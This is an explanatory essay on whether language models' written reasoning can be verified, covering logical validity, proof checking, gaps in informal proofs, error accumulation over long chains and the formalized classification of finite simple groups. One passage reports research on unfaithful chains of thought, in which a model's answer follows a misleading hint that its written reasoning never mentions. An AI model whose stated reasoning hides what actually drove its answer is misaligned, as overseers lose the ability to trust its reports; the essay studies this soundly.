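# Whether the logic of large language models can be verified, and why written reasoning is hard to check

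## What it means to verify a language model's logic

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that generates text. When a question takes some working out, the model usually writes a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that comes before or alongside the answer. Verifying the model's logic means establishing that this reasoning is correct, by some test other than how convincing it sounds. Logicians had such tests for arguments long before computers existed, and most of the vocabulary of verification comes from logic.

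### Valid and sound arguments

In logic, an argument is a conclusion together with the premises meant to support it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument whose premises are all true is sound. Both definitions depend on entailment, which holds when the conclusion is true in every case where the premises are true.

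Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have an absurd conclusion. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were.

An invalid argument is harder to spot when its premises and conclusion are all true. The logic course notes *Philosophy 112* give an example: some ducks are birds, no birds are mammals, therefore no ducks are mammals. The argument is invalid because the first premise covers only some ducks, so the premises leave open the possibility that other ducks are mammals.

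A correct answer from a language model is only weak evidence that the argument leading to it is valid, and an invalid argument does not show that the answer is wrong. Checking validity also does not catch false premises, so someone has to check those separately against evidence from the world.

### A derivation and its check

Because validity depends on form, a machine can test an argument for validity if someone has written it as a derivation. A derivation is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom, a premise, or the result of applying a named inference rule to earlier formulas. An axiom is assumed throughout a subject, while a premise is assumed only for the particular argument. An inference rule permits a new formula when earlier formulas have a certain form.

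Two rules are enough for a small example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines both. Modus ponens lets you infer ψ from the lines θ → ψ ("if θ then ψ") and θ. Universal instantiation lets you infer, from a line of the form ∀x θ ("for every x, θ holds"), θ with a particular name in place of x. The example comes from *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022), which tested early models on small puzzles about categories of animals.

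| Line | Formula | In English | Justification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ∀x (Cat(x) → Carnivore(x)) | Every cat is a carnivore | Premise |
| 2 | Cat(fae) | Fae is a cat | Premise |
| 3 | Cat(fae) → Carnivore(fae) | If Fae is a cat, Fae is a carnivore | Universal instantiation, line 1 |
| 4 | Carnivore(fae) | Fae is a carnivore | Modus ponens, lines 3 and 2 |

A mechanical check goes down the list once. For lines 1 and 2, it confirms that the formula is among the stated premises. For line 3, it confirms that line 1 begins with ∀x, removes that, replaces every remaining x with "fae", and compares the result with line 3 symbol by symbol. For line 4, it splits line 3 at the arrow and confirms that the left half matches line 2 and the right half matches line 4. It also confirms that every cited line comes before the line that cites it. The whole procedure requires no knowledge of what a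 cat is, and a short program can carry it out.

Suppose line 2 were Carnivore(fae) and line 4 were Cat(fae), so the argument went from "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a cat". The left half of line 3 is Cat(fae), which does not match the new line 2, so the check fails at line 4. In English, this kind of mistake is easy to miss. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*. Alex is an engineer and not a manager, and a model infers that Alex lacks access to a resource because Alex is not a manager. But being a manager is only one way to get access, and Alex has it as an engineer. Their remedy is to make the model write out, at every step, which earlier lines the step depends on, what it concludes, and which rule justifies the conclusion.

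Matching symbols is useful only if the rules never lead from truth to falsehood. Logicians have proved that the rules of the standard system of first-order logic, the logic of "every", "some", "not", "and", "or" and "if", never do, so any conclusion that has a derivation follows from the premises. They call this property soundness too, and in the same sense a checker is sound if it never accepts a false proof. The system also has the converse property, completeness, which means that every conclusion that follows from the premises has a derivation.

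### Where a chain of thought comes from

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program around the network picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same loop produces a chain of thought. In 2022 researchers typically got one by putting a few worked examples before the question, as Saparov and He did. Many current models write one without being asked, because their developers trained them to.

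When a language model generates text, nothing checks whether the sentence after "therefore" follows from the sentences before it, so an invalid step can appear if it is probable enough to be picked. In its first round of training, the model learns to give high probability to whatever token came next in an enormous body of text. A lot of that text contains good reasoning, which the model can pick up. InstructGPT and GPT-3, the models that Saparov and He tested, were already quite good at single deductive steps but had trouble choosing which of several valid steps to take. Later training often rewards the model for correct final answers, which improves the answers, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this reward carries no information about whether the deductions in between were valid.

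### Three questions in one

Verifying a language model's logic can mean checking whether a particular written argument is valid, whether that argument actually produced the answer, or whether the model reasons validly on every input. Each question needs a different kind of evidence, and answering one doesn't settle the others.

Whether a written argument is valid depends only on the text and the premises, so it can be checked without seeing inside the model. A model's arguments can be less reliable than its answers. Zhang and colleagues tested a model on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in English, before giving it their own training. It chose the right answer 88.89% of the time. Its proof steps scored 64.46 out of 100 on a measure of whether each conclusion followed from the lines it cited, and 38.87 on a stricter measure that also required the step to fit the rule it named. The 64.46 is the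 better guide to validity, since a step that follows but names the wrong rule fails only the stricter measure, and it is still well below 88.89.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a similar gap in 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the correct answers came with reasoning that fell below the study's quality threshold. That threshold doesn't test strict logical validity, and results from models this small don't show how the strongest models behave. Still, the results show that a correct answer can be weak evidence that the accompanying reasoning is good.

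Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) says a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combined to guide the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the information that matters for the answer passes from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, and unfaithful when some of it bypasses the chain of thought. The standard example is a prompt that contains a misleading hint, where the model's answer follows the hint but its reasoning never mentions it. This pattern appears often in the experiments surveyed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

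A model's written reasoning can be valid or faithful without being both. A model might take its answer from a hint and then write a flawless derivation of it, which would be valid but unfaithful. Or it might actually infer "Alex has no access" from "Alex is not a manager" and write down that inference, which would be faithful but invalid. Definitions of faithfulness vary a little. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* includes logical correctness among the conditions for a faithful explanation, while the older definition by Jacovi and Goldberg, which *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes in one of its prompts, requires only an accurate account of the process behind the prediction. The narrower definition is more useful because people need the two properties for different purposes. A mathematician with a valid proof has little reason to care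 how the model found it, whereas someone who wants to know why a model turned down a loan application mainly needs an accurate account of how it decided.

The claim that the model reasons validly on every input is much stronger, and testing can't establish it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens. But testing can refute the claim, and has done so for the models that researchers have examined closely. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write and check proofs in a very simple formal language. The models often wrote proofs containing an invalid inference that they could recognize as invalid when shown it on its own. So a model that judges an inference correctly in one setting may get it wrong in another.

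Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2025) found a similar effect from rewording problems in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs*, an earlier version of the study. They took problems of the form "given these premises, prove this" and moved the premises into the statement to be proved, as "prove that if these premises hold, so does this". The change doesn't affect the logic, and a reasoner who followed the rules would need only a few extra lines. Yet the scores of even the best models dropped, especially on the larger problems.

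### Checking a proof and finding one

Checking the derivation about Fae meant reading it once from top to bottom. A longer derivation takes longer to check, but the check always finishes with a yes or a no. Finding a derivation is a different kind of task.

In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide, in finitely many steps, whether any formula of first-order logic is valid. This was the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". A formula is valid if it is true whatever its names and predicates stand for. An argument is valid exactly when the formula "if all the premises, then the conclusion" is valid, so the procedure would also have determined whether any argument expressible in first-order logic is valid. Some mathematicians dreaded a solution, including G. H. Hardy, who said in a 1928 lecture that with such a set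 of rules "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end".

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Turing's proof, in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, starts from an idealized computing machine that prints symbols on a tape. For any such machine, Turing constructed a formula that says, in effect, that the machine prints a 0 at some point, and showed that the formula is provable exactly when the machine does print one. A general method for identifying provable formulas could therefore be used to determine which machines ever print a 0, and Turing had already shown that no machine can do that for all machines. The proof is about provable formulas, which by completeness are the same as the valid ones, as Jack Copeland explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*.

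The result leaves half of the task possible. Turing also described a machine that proves all the provable formulas, one after another. If a formula is provable, the machine will eventually prove it. If it isn't, the machine runs forever without proving it, and in general an observer can't tell whether to keep waiting. Around 1940 Turing told the mathematician Max Newman that he saw no essential difference between a machine for checking proofs and a machine for finding them. That's fair in principle, since anyone with a checker can feed it every possible string of symbols in order of length until one passes. But no machine can compute in advance the maximum time a successful search could take for any given formula. If one could, a search that ran past the maximum would show that the formula has no proof, which would solve the decision problem after all.

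Some parts of first-order logic have decision procedures. One such part contains the formulas in which every predicate applies to a single thing, like Cat(x), so a program could settle the puzzle about Fae without anyone supplying a derivation. No general procedure can exist once formulas include relations, such as "x is greater than y".

We can still check a language model's argument if the model supplies a derivation, and it doesn't matter whether the model found it by insight or by luck. Proof assistants such as Lean separate finding a proof from checking it. They check whether a proof follows from basic axioms using only the rules of logic (Plus, *Kevin Buzzard and Big Proof*, 2025). If a sound checker accepts a derivation, the conclusion follows from the premises, but a rejection shows only that this derivation failed. The conclusion may still follow by another route, and no general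 method exists for finding out whether it does.

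## What a written argument leaves unsaid

Hardly anyone writes out derivations. Mathematicians write proofs in ordinary sentences with some symbols, and language models mostly do the same. Such proofs have gaps, where the reader must supply a premise or an inference. Many gaps are deliberate. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, discusses the philosopher Don Fallis's explanation that writing out every step is an inefficient way to communicate with colleagues who can fill in the missing steps themselves.

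### Kinds of gap

The simplest gap is an unstated premise. "This bridge is iron, so it will rust" isn't valid as written. It becomes valid if the reader adds that iron always rusts in damp air and that the bridge stands in damp air. Stating these premises also lets readers dispute them, for instance by pointing out that paint keeps iron from rusting.

When a writer skips an inference, the premises are all stated but the conclusion is several steps away. Writers often mark these gaps with "clearly", which means they found the step easy but is no evidence that it is right. When they write "similarly", the reader has to repeat an earlier argument with something changed, which works only if the earlier argument didn't depend on the thing that changed.

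Other gaps come from sentences with more than one meaning. "Some number is larger than any given number" could mean that every number has a larger one, or that a single number is larger than all of them. For whole numbers, the first is true and the second is false. In logical notation, the two differ in the order of the quantifiers, the symbols for "every" (∀) and "some" (∃). The first is written ∀x ∃y (y > x) and the second ∃y ∀x (y > x). Pronouns can also be ambiguous. "a divides b and it is even, so both are even" is valid if "it" means a. If "it" means b, the argument is invalid, because 3 divides 6 and 6 is even, but 3 is odd.

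A word can also change its meaning partway through an argument. Suppose a medical trial found a significant effect, and doctors should act on significant effects. It doesn't follow that doctors should act on this one if "significant" means "hard to explain by chance" in the first premise and "large enough to matter" in the second. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) quotes the mathematician Yuri Manin, who thought that, apart from outright mistakes, inadequate definitions were usually the main difficulty in checking a proof.

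Finally, a writer may cite a known result without checking its conditions. For example, a continuous function on an interval from 0 to 1 must reach a largest value if the interval includes its endpoints. Without them, the function may have no largest value, just as there is no largest number below 1. A proof that cites this theorem without mentioning the endpoints leaves the reader to look up the condition and confirm it.

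### The square root of 2 with its gaps filled

Hamami's main example is the proof that √2 is irrational in Hardy and Wright's textbook on number theory. Suppose √2 is rational. Then a² = 2b² for some integers a and b with no common factor. So a² is even, and therefore a is even. Put a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so 2c² = b², and b is even too. This contradicts the assumption that a and b have no common factor. The proof makes nine statements, counting the supposition and the contradiction.

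The version below fills the gaps to the level of school algebra. The last column marks the lines that correspond to a statement in the textbook.

| Line | Statement | Why it follows | In the textbook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Suppose an integer n is not even | Supposition | |
| 2 | n = 2k + 1 for some integer k | Every integer is even or one more than an even number | |
| 3 | n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 | Square line 2 | |
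| 4 | n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1 | Algebra | |
| 5 | 2k² + 2k is an integer | Sums and products of integers are integers | |
| 6 | n² is not even | Lines 4 and 5; one more than an even number is never even | |
| 7 | For every integer n, if n² is even, n is even | Lines 1 to 6 | |
| 8 | Suppose √2 is rational | Supposition | Yes |
| 9 | √2 = a/b, where a and b are integers with no common factor above 1 and b is not 0 | Definition of "rational"; every fraction has a lowest form | |
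| 10 | a = √2 × b | Multiply line 9 by b | |
| 11 | a² = 2b² | Square line 10 | Yes |
| 12 | b² is an integer | Products of integers are integers | |
| 13 | a² is even | Lines 11 and 12; definition of "even" | Yes |
| 14 | a is even | Lines 7 and 13 | Yes |
| 15 | a = 2c for some integer c | Definition of "even" | Yes |
| 16 | a² = 4c² | Square line 15 | |
| 17 | 4c² = 2b² | Lines 11 and 16 | Yes |
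| 18 | 2c² = b² | Divide line 17 by 2 | Yes |
| 19 | c² is an integer | Products of integers are integers | |
| 20 | b² is even | Lines 18 and 19; definition of "even" | |
| 21 | b is even | Lines 7 and 20 | Yes |
| 22 | 2 divides both a and b | Lines 14 and 21 | |
| 23 | Contradiction | Lines 9 and 22 | Yes |
| 24 | √2 is irrational | Lines 8 to 23 | |

The nine statements of the textbook proof have become 24 lines. Seven of the new lines prove that an integer with an even square is itself even. The textbook proof uses this fact twice without stating it.

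The textbook proof that √2 is irrational depends on the step from "a² is even" to "a is even". If we replace 2 with 4 throughout, and "even" with "divisible by 4", the proof reads just as smoothly but concludes that √4, which is 2, is irrational. The mistake is in the step from "a² is divisible by 4" to "a is divisible by 4", which fails when a is 2. A reader who accepted the original step as obvious could easily accept this one too.

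The 24 lines still aren't a derivation, because lines 2 and 9 rely on facts that need their own proofs and line 4 combines several rules of algebra. Even steps of pure logic get longer when they are fully derived. Anyone would accept in one step that if P implies Q and Q implies R, then P implies R. *An in-depth human study of the mathematical reasoning abilities in Large Language Models* (Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo, 2025) gives a seven-line derivation of this in a standard system with 14 axioms and modus ponens as its only rule.

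### Why the rules can't all become premises

A writer can't close every gap in an argument by adding premises, so the reader always has something left to do. Lewis Carroll showed why in 1895, in a short dialogue called *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Nobody replied to it in print during Carroll's lifetime (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017), but it has since become a classic of the philosophy of logic.

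The Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid. Premise A is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Premise B is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise doesn't yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to grant that as well, so they write it down as premise C. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, and asks why it must accept Z. Achilles answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and that becomes premise D. Premise E follows in the same way. Months later they are still adding premises, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps in the notebook.

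Each new premise is a true statement about what follows from what, but the Tortoise never draws a conclusion from any of them. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* draws the usual moral that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. In the derivation about Fae the cat, modus ponens was an operation that the checking program performed on the formulas, not one of the formulas.

The same limit applies if you ask a language model to spell out its reasoning in more detail. The extra text may supply missing premises and break long steps into short ones, but someone or something still has to apply the rules correctly to what the model has written.

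### Whether prose can be checked as it stands

Once the rules are built into the checker, the remaining problem is the prose. There's a simple argument that nobody can check prose as it stands. A proof is correct only if some formal derivation matches it, but its text doesn't determine which one. So anyone checking the text has to choose a derivation first, and can't tell from the text alone whether they chose the right one.

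Many mathematicians accept the first premise. Saunders Mac Lane described a proof in practice as a sketch with enough detail for a "routine translation" into a formal proof. In 2004 the philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed a looser connection, the derivation-indicator view, in which an ordinary proof indicates that a derivation exists without necessarily encoding it. Weatherall and Wolfson say this view is attractive because it explains why mathematicians agree so readily about which proofs are correct. Carl and Koepke, in *Interpreting Naproche*, offer some practical support with a program that turns simple proof texts into derivations, although these are the easiest case.

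Hamami gives a much more detailed account of how the match could work. Students start with elementary rules of logic and a few accepted facts, and whenever they prove something, they can turn it into a new rule. Someone who has proved line 7 of the table can then go from "a² is even" to "a is even" in one move. When trained readers meet a step in a proof, they check whether it fits a rule they know. If it doesn't, they look for a short chain of steps that each fit one. Since every new rule was built from earlier ones, an algorithm could in principle unpack the whole proof into a derivation. The logician John Robinson had objected that translating proofs into formal logic is often surprisingly hard. Hamami answers that "routine" means mechanical, and a mechanical procedure can be very hard to carry out.

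Tanswell supports the second premise in *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs*, pointing out that a single informal proof has many different formal counterparts. In a passage that Hamami quotes, Tanswell asks what would stop a proof from matching both a correct derivation and an incorrect one. Hamami replies that the relevant derivations are those the routine translation produces, and that translating a proof a reader has correctly judged to be rigorous always produces a correct derivation. That may answer Tanswell, but it's little help with an unchecked argument from a language model, because the guarantee applies only after someone has correctly judged the argument to be rigorous.

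Tanswell's worry also comes up in practice. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) discusses a flawed version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the numbers up to N, plus one. No number up to N divides M (the reader has to add "except 1"). Therefore M is prime, and it's larger than N, which is a contradiction. DeDeo and Duede count "therefore M is prime" as an error, since a number with no divisors from 2 to N may still not be prime. If N is 5, for example, M is 121, which is 11 × 11.

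But a generous reader can defend the step. If N is the largest prime, as the proof supposes, then no prime smaller than M divides M, and any number above 1 with that property is prime. The step is valid only if "therefore" refers to that supposition as well as to the previous sentence, and the text leaves this unclear.

Proving Euclid's theorem in a proof assistant wouldn't settle this, because a correct derivation can avoid the doubtful step. DeDeo and Duede distinguish a thin reading of the first premise, on which any derivation of the theorem will do, from a thick one, on which the derivation has to correspond to the particular proof. Only the thick reading is useful for checking an argument. They say a derivation corresponds to a proof only if it represents the same theorem and tracks the same reasoning. An early formal proof of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, tracked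 the reasoning but didn't represent the same theorem, because under its definition of "prime" there were no primes.

Most critics have disputed the first premise instead. In 1999 Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement was true. He argued that it would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians develop their methods and concepts by searching for proofs. He also argued that translating a proof into a formal system loses the meaning of its terms. Rav seems right about the oracle, but his point concerns what proofs are good for, and a proof full of new ideas can still be wrong.

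Weatherall and Wolfson go further and argue that a proof can be valuable to mathematicians without being formalizable, and vice versa. On their account, the two usually coincide because logicians designed formal systems to capture the proofs that mathematicians already accepted. But they doubt that anyone could produce an accepted proof that no formal system could capture. If they're right about that, the first premise is still a reasonable test of correctness, even if it's a poor account of why mathematicians value proofs.

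In *Why the naïve Derivation Recipe model cannot explain…*, Larvor (2016) raises a difficulty similar to Carroll's. If a proof is an argument that a derivation exists, then "a derivation exists" is itself a mathematical conclusion, and something has to explain how the prose establishes it. Explaining it by a further derivation would start a regress. Hamami stops the regress by having the reader first judge the proof by ordinary standards and then infer that a derivation exists, but this relies on the reader's judgment.

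De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, makes that judgment central. A proof has to be shareable, so people with the right training must be able to grasp its content and supposed correctness from a written or spoken version, even one with gaps. De Toffoli calls an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts a "simil-proof", and some simil-proofs are wrong. For example, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but within months mathematicians checking it found a serious gap, which he repaired after about a year of work with Richard Taylor.

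So I would weaken the argument's conclusion.

Even a trained reader can check a written argument only by filling in what it leaves unsaid, so the result depends partly on the reader.

### A gap for one reader and not for another

Hamami allows a writer to skip a step only if readers in the field know how to fill it in and can do so in a reasonable time. By that standard, the same sentence can be acceptable in one place and inadequate in another. A student starting number theory may well stop at "therefore a is even", but could accept it at once if the textbook had proved line 7 a page earlier.

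*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows what happens when a grader doesn't share the local conventions. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini each graded the same 30 student answers to a hard five-part proof question from an undergraduate course on economics and computing. In the system, two copies of the model graded independently and a third chose the better grading.

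When grading the quality of the solution, the graduate assistants and the undergraduates chose the same grade 86.67% of the time. The model's grade matched the graduate assistants' 67.33% of the time and the undergraduates' 62.67%. The gap was widest on the last part of the question, where the two groups agreed on 93.33% of answers and the model matched either group on only 33.33%.

One reason was that the model gave lower grades to students who skipped a few logical steps, even when the course's conventions allowed it. The prompt contained the problem, the grading rubric, the instructor's solution and the student's answer, but no separate explanation of which steps students could skip. A sample rubric from the course requires "an appropriate level of detail", which is hard to apply without knowing how much detail is appropriate in that course.

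Skipped steps caused only some of the disagreement. The model often found a real mistake and penalized it more heavily than the assistants did, and it sometimes marked students down for taking a different approach from the instructor's, despite an instruction in the prompt not to require a match. Mahinpei and colleagues don't count how many of the lower grades came from each cause. They studied one course and one model, which the course staff had picked in spring 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

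Even a stronger model might have had to guess at the conventions. The model's strictness would have suited some other readers, such as students who hadn't yet learned to fill in the missing steps. The human graders knew the course, but when they disagreed with each other, it was often because one of them had missed an error.

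## Why long chains of reasoning are hard to check

A reader who can check any single step of an argument may still be unable to vouch for a thousand steps, partly because the small chance of missing an error at each step adds up.

### How small error rates add up

If each step of an argument has a probability ε of being wrong, independently of the other steps, the probability that all N steps are correct is (1 − ε)^N. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) applies this formula to language models. If ε is 0.001, a chain of 1,000 steps has a 0.37 probability of containing no errors.

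If a reader catches 90% of errors and never objects to a correct step, a step passes when it is correct (probability 0.999) or when it is wrong and the reader misses it (0.001 × 0.1), which makes 0.9991 in total. A step that passes is therefore correct with probability 0.999/0.9991, or about 0.9999. If the reader reports finding no errors, the probability that every step is correct is 0.90 for a chain of 1,000 steps, but it is back down to 0.37 for 10,000 steps.

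| Steps | Nobody checks | One reader finds nothing | Two independent readers find nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

A reader who checks 10,000 steps is very unlikely to find no errors. On average, the chain contains ten errors and the reader catches nine, so the chance of finding none is about 1 in 8,000. Typically, the reader finds several errors and fixes them. If every fix is right, about one error remains on average, and the probability that none remains is again 0.37.

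The last column probably overstates how much a second reading helps, because two readers with the same training tend to miss the same errors.

### Errors that cluster, and errors that do no harm

In practice, a step is more likely to be wrong when the step before it was wrong. In the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyzes, models made an error in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed an error. The difference is much larger for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose every step people had labeled as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For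 agents operating a computer through a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

For a given average error rate, more chains escape errors altogether when errors cluster. If each step depended only on the one before, the software figures would give a long-run error rate of about 4.8% of steps. If every step had that chance of error regardless of earlier steps, a run of 28 steps, the average length in the software data, would be free of error with probability 0.25. With clustering, the probability is 0.43, because the agent has only a 3.0% chance of going wrong at each step while everything so far is right. The probability still shrinks exponentially with length, but more slowly.

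In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) dispute the claim that reliability falls exponentially with length. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. Success then depends on a small number of decisions, and if that number stops growing, a longer text need not be less reliable. This seems right for a long answer that is mostly elaboration, but it's less reassuring for a proof, where each new case or lemma can bring new decisions.

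Some errors in a chain of thought also don't affect the conclusion, because the model detects them and starts again. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models reconsidered any step whose confidence score fell below 0.5. Results improved overall, although earlier studies had found that models often struggle to correct themselves without outside information.

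In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs where they had made a mistake. Software agents recovered much more often than terminal agents (72% against 19%), apparently because failing tests and error messages exposed their mistakes. These comparisons rest on fairly small samples. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistake in only about one run in seven. An invalid step in a written argument doesn't trigger a failing test or an error message, so readers can't count on those to expose it.

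### The argument from length

The arithmetic assumes a reader who can judge every step. A more general argument is that no such reader exists for long enough reasoning. One bad step can invalidate the conclusion, so a checker has to understand every step, and no one person understands every step of a very long argument.

The classification of finite simple groups, widely considered the longest proof ever written by people, is the best test of how hard long reasoning is to check. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Combining any two transformations in the collection gives one that is also in it, and each has an inverse in the collection. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, somewhat as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite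 families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The original proof covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) by Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics.

This theorem is a claim that the list is complete, so a single bad step that wrongly ruled out a group would make it false. In *The Classification*, Ronan tells of a group theorist who "disproved" the existence of the Rudvalis group, one of the 26, by assuming only that it contains a subgroup that it does contain. Someone may have done the same to another group and never found out, because nobody strongly expected that group to exist.

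Mathematicians have found errors in the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but so far none has invalidated it. The classification was big news in 1983, but its treatment of one class, the quasithin groups, turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled this gap only in 2004, according to Lipton's *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018). Their repair took 1,221 pages, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网. In a 2004 article, partly reproduced in the University of St Andrews' *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that other gaps had come to light over the previous twenty years and that mathematicians had quickly closed most of them.

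Axiom found another serious error in 2026, when it produced a computer-checked version of the proof. Most of the problems it found in the published arguments were minor, but 34 were noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网 reports that a key claim in John Walter's 1986 proof of the theorem is false, with the group PSL₂(49) as a counterexample. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, on a new theorem to fill the gap. The formal proof takes a different route, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

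So a false claim remained for forty years in a proof that many other results depend on, and the theorem survived. This suggests that errors in good mathematics can often be repaired, but it is weaker evidence about arguments in general, because mathematicians had reasons besides the proof to believe this theorem. For instance, Solomon's *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* reports that they discovered 21 sporadic groups between 1965 and 1975 and none after that. A new argument from a language model may have no such support, in which case an error in one step leaves the reader with little reason to believe the conclusion.

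The claim that checking takes understanding holds for the proof as people wrote it. Some of the articles cited others that nobody published, and Aschbacher noted that some results the authors treated as "well-known" had no proof in the literature. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, adds that authors left out conditions they had stated earlier, or expected readers to see that two different definitions were equivalent. An outsider could not fill these gaps. But the claim fails once someone has written the whole proof formally, because a machine can check a derivation without understanding anything, as with Fae the cat.

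A reader who understands the steps may still not check them. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who found an error in one of his own papers, thought that readers of complicated papers get lazy. In Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used To Be*, he says that a technical argument that is hard to check, comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments known to be correct is "hardly ever checked in detail". Language models write fluently in the style of correct mathematics, which gives readers one of the same reasons not to check.

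According to 虎嗅网, no one had ever read the entire proof of the classification of finite simple groups from beginning to end, though that doesn't mean no one could. Lyons, Solomon and Daniel Gorenstein began rewriting the proof as a single series of books in the early 1980s, and others later joined them. In 2018 Solomon reported that seven of a planned twelve volumes were out. A determined specialist could perhaps read all twelve, so better writing can make some long arguments possible for one person to follow.

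For now, mathematicians have to divide the work on long proofs, which creates new places for errors. Each specialist relies on results from other people's papers and can lose track of the conditions under which those results hold. Axiom counts dropped hypotheses among the common minor problems. 韩 describes a formal version of one part of the classification of finite simple groups, the Bender–Suzuki theorem. It has 30,298 statements with 186,187 dependencies between them, and the longest chain is 458 levels deep. If a human author got one statement in a thousand wrong, a proof that size would contain about 30 errors.

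In *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, Aschbacher (2005) says it's impossible to write out a very long and complicated argument without error, and asks whether such a "proof" is really a proof. The history suggests that it can be good grounds for belief. But those grounds include a lot of trust in other specialists, and in this case a false claim stood for four decades while specialists trusted each other's work.

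### Finding the first error

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the length of a record of an agent's work affects models' ability to check it. People labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 records as helpful, neutral or wrong, and 20 models then did the same. On the longest quarter of the records in each dataset, the models' accuracy at labeling steps fell by 3.8 to 13.49 percentage points. Their accuracy at identifying the first wrong step fell more, by 10.79 to 21.67 points.

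The labeling rules help explain the difference. Steps that depend on a mistake also count as wrong until the agent corrects it, so a model that detects the mistake late can still label many later steps correctly. When the task is to identify the first error, only one answer is correct, and a longer record contains more steps that the model could wrongly choose. Length may not be the only cause, though, because longer records tend to come from harder tasks, and in three of the four datasets the failed runs were longer than the successful ones.

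Rahman and colleagues also found that models had more trouble locating the first mistake in longer failed runs. On scientific data analysis, where runs averaged 10 steps, the best of six models located it in 63.2% of runs. The best results were 32.3% on terminal tasks, which averaged 33 steps, and 26.8% on software tasks, which averaged 28. These tasks differ in more than length. Rahman and colleagues say the effect also holds within each kind of task, but they give no numbers. They also trained a much smaller model to find first mistakes, and it beat the larger ones, so some of the difficulty comes from a lack of suitable training. Length has mattered little when models check short formal proofs.

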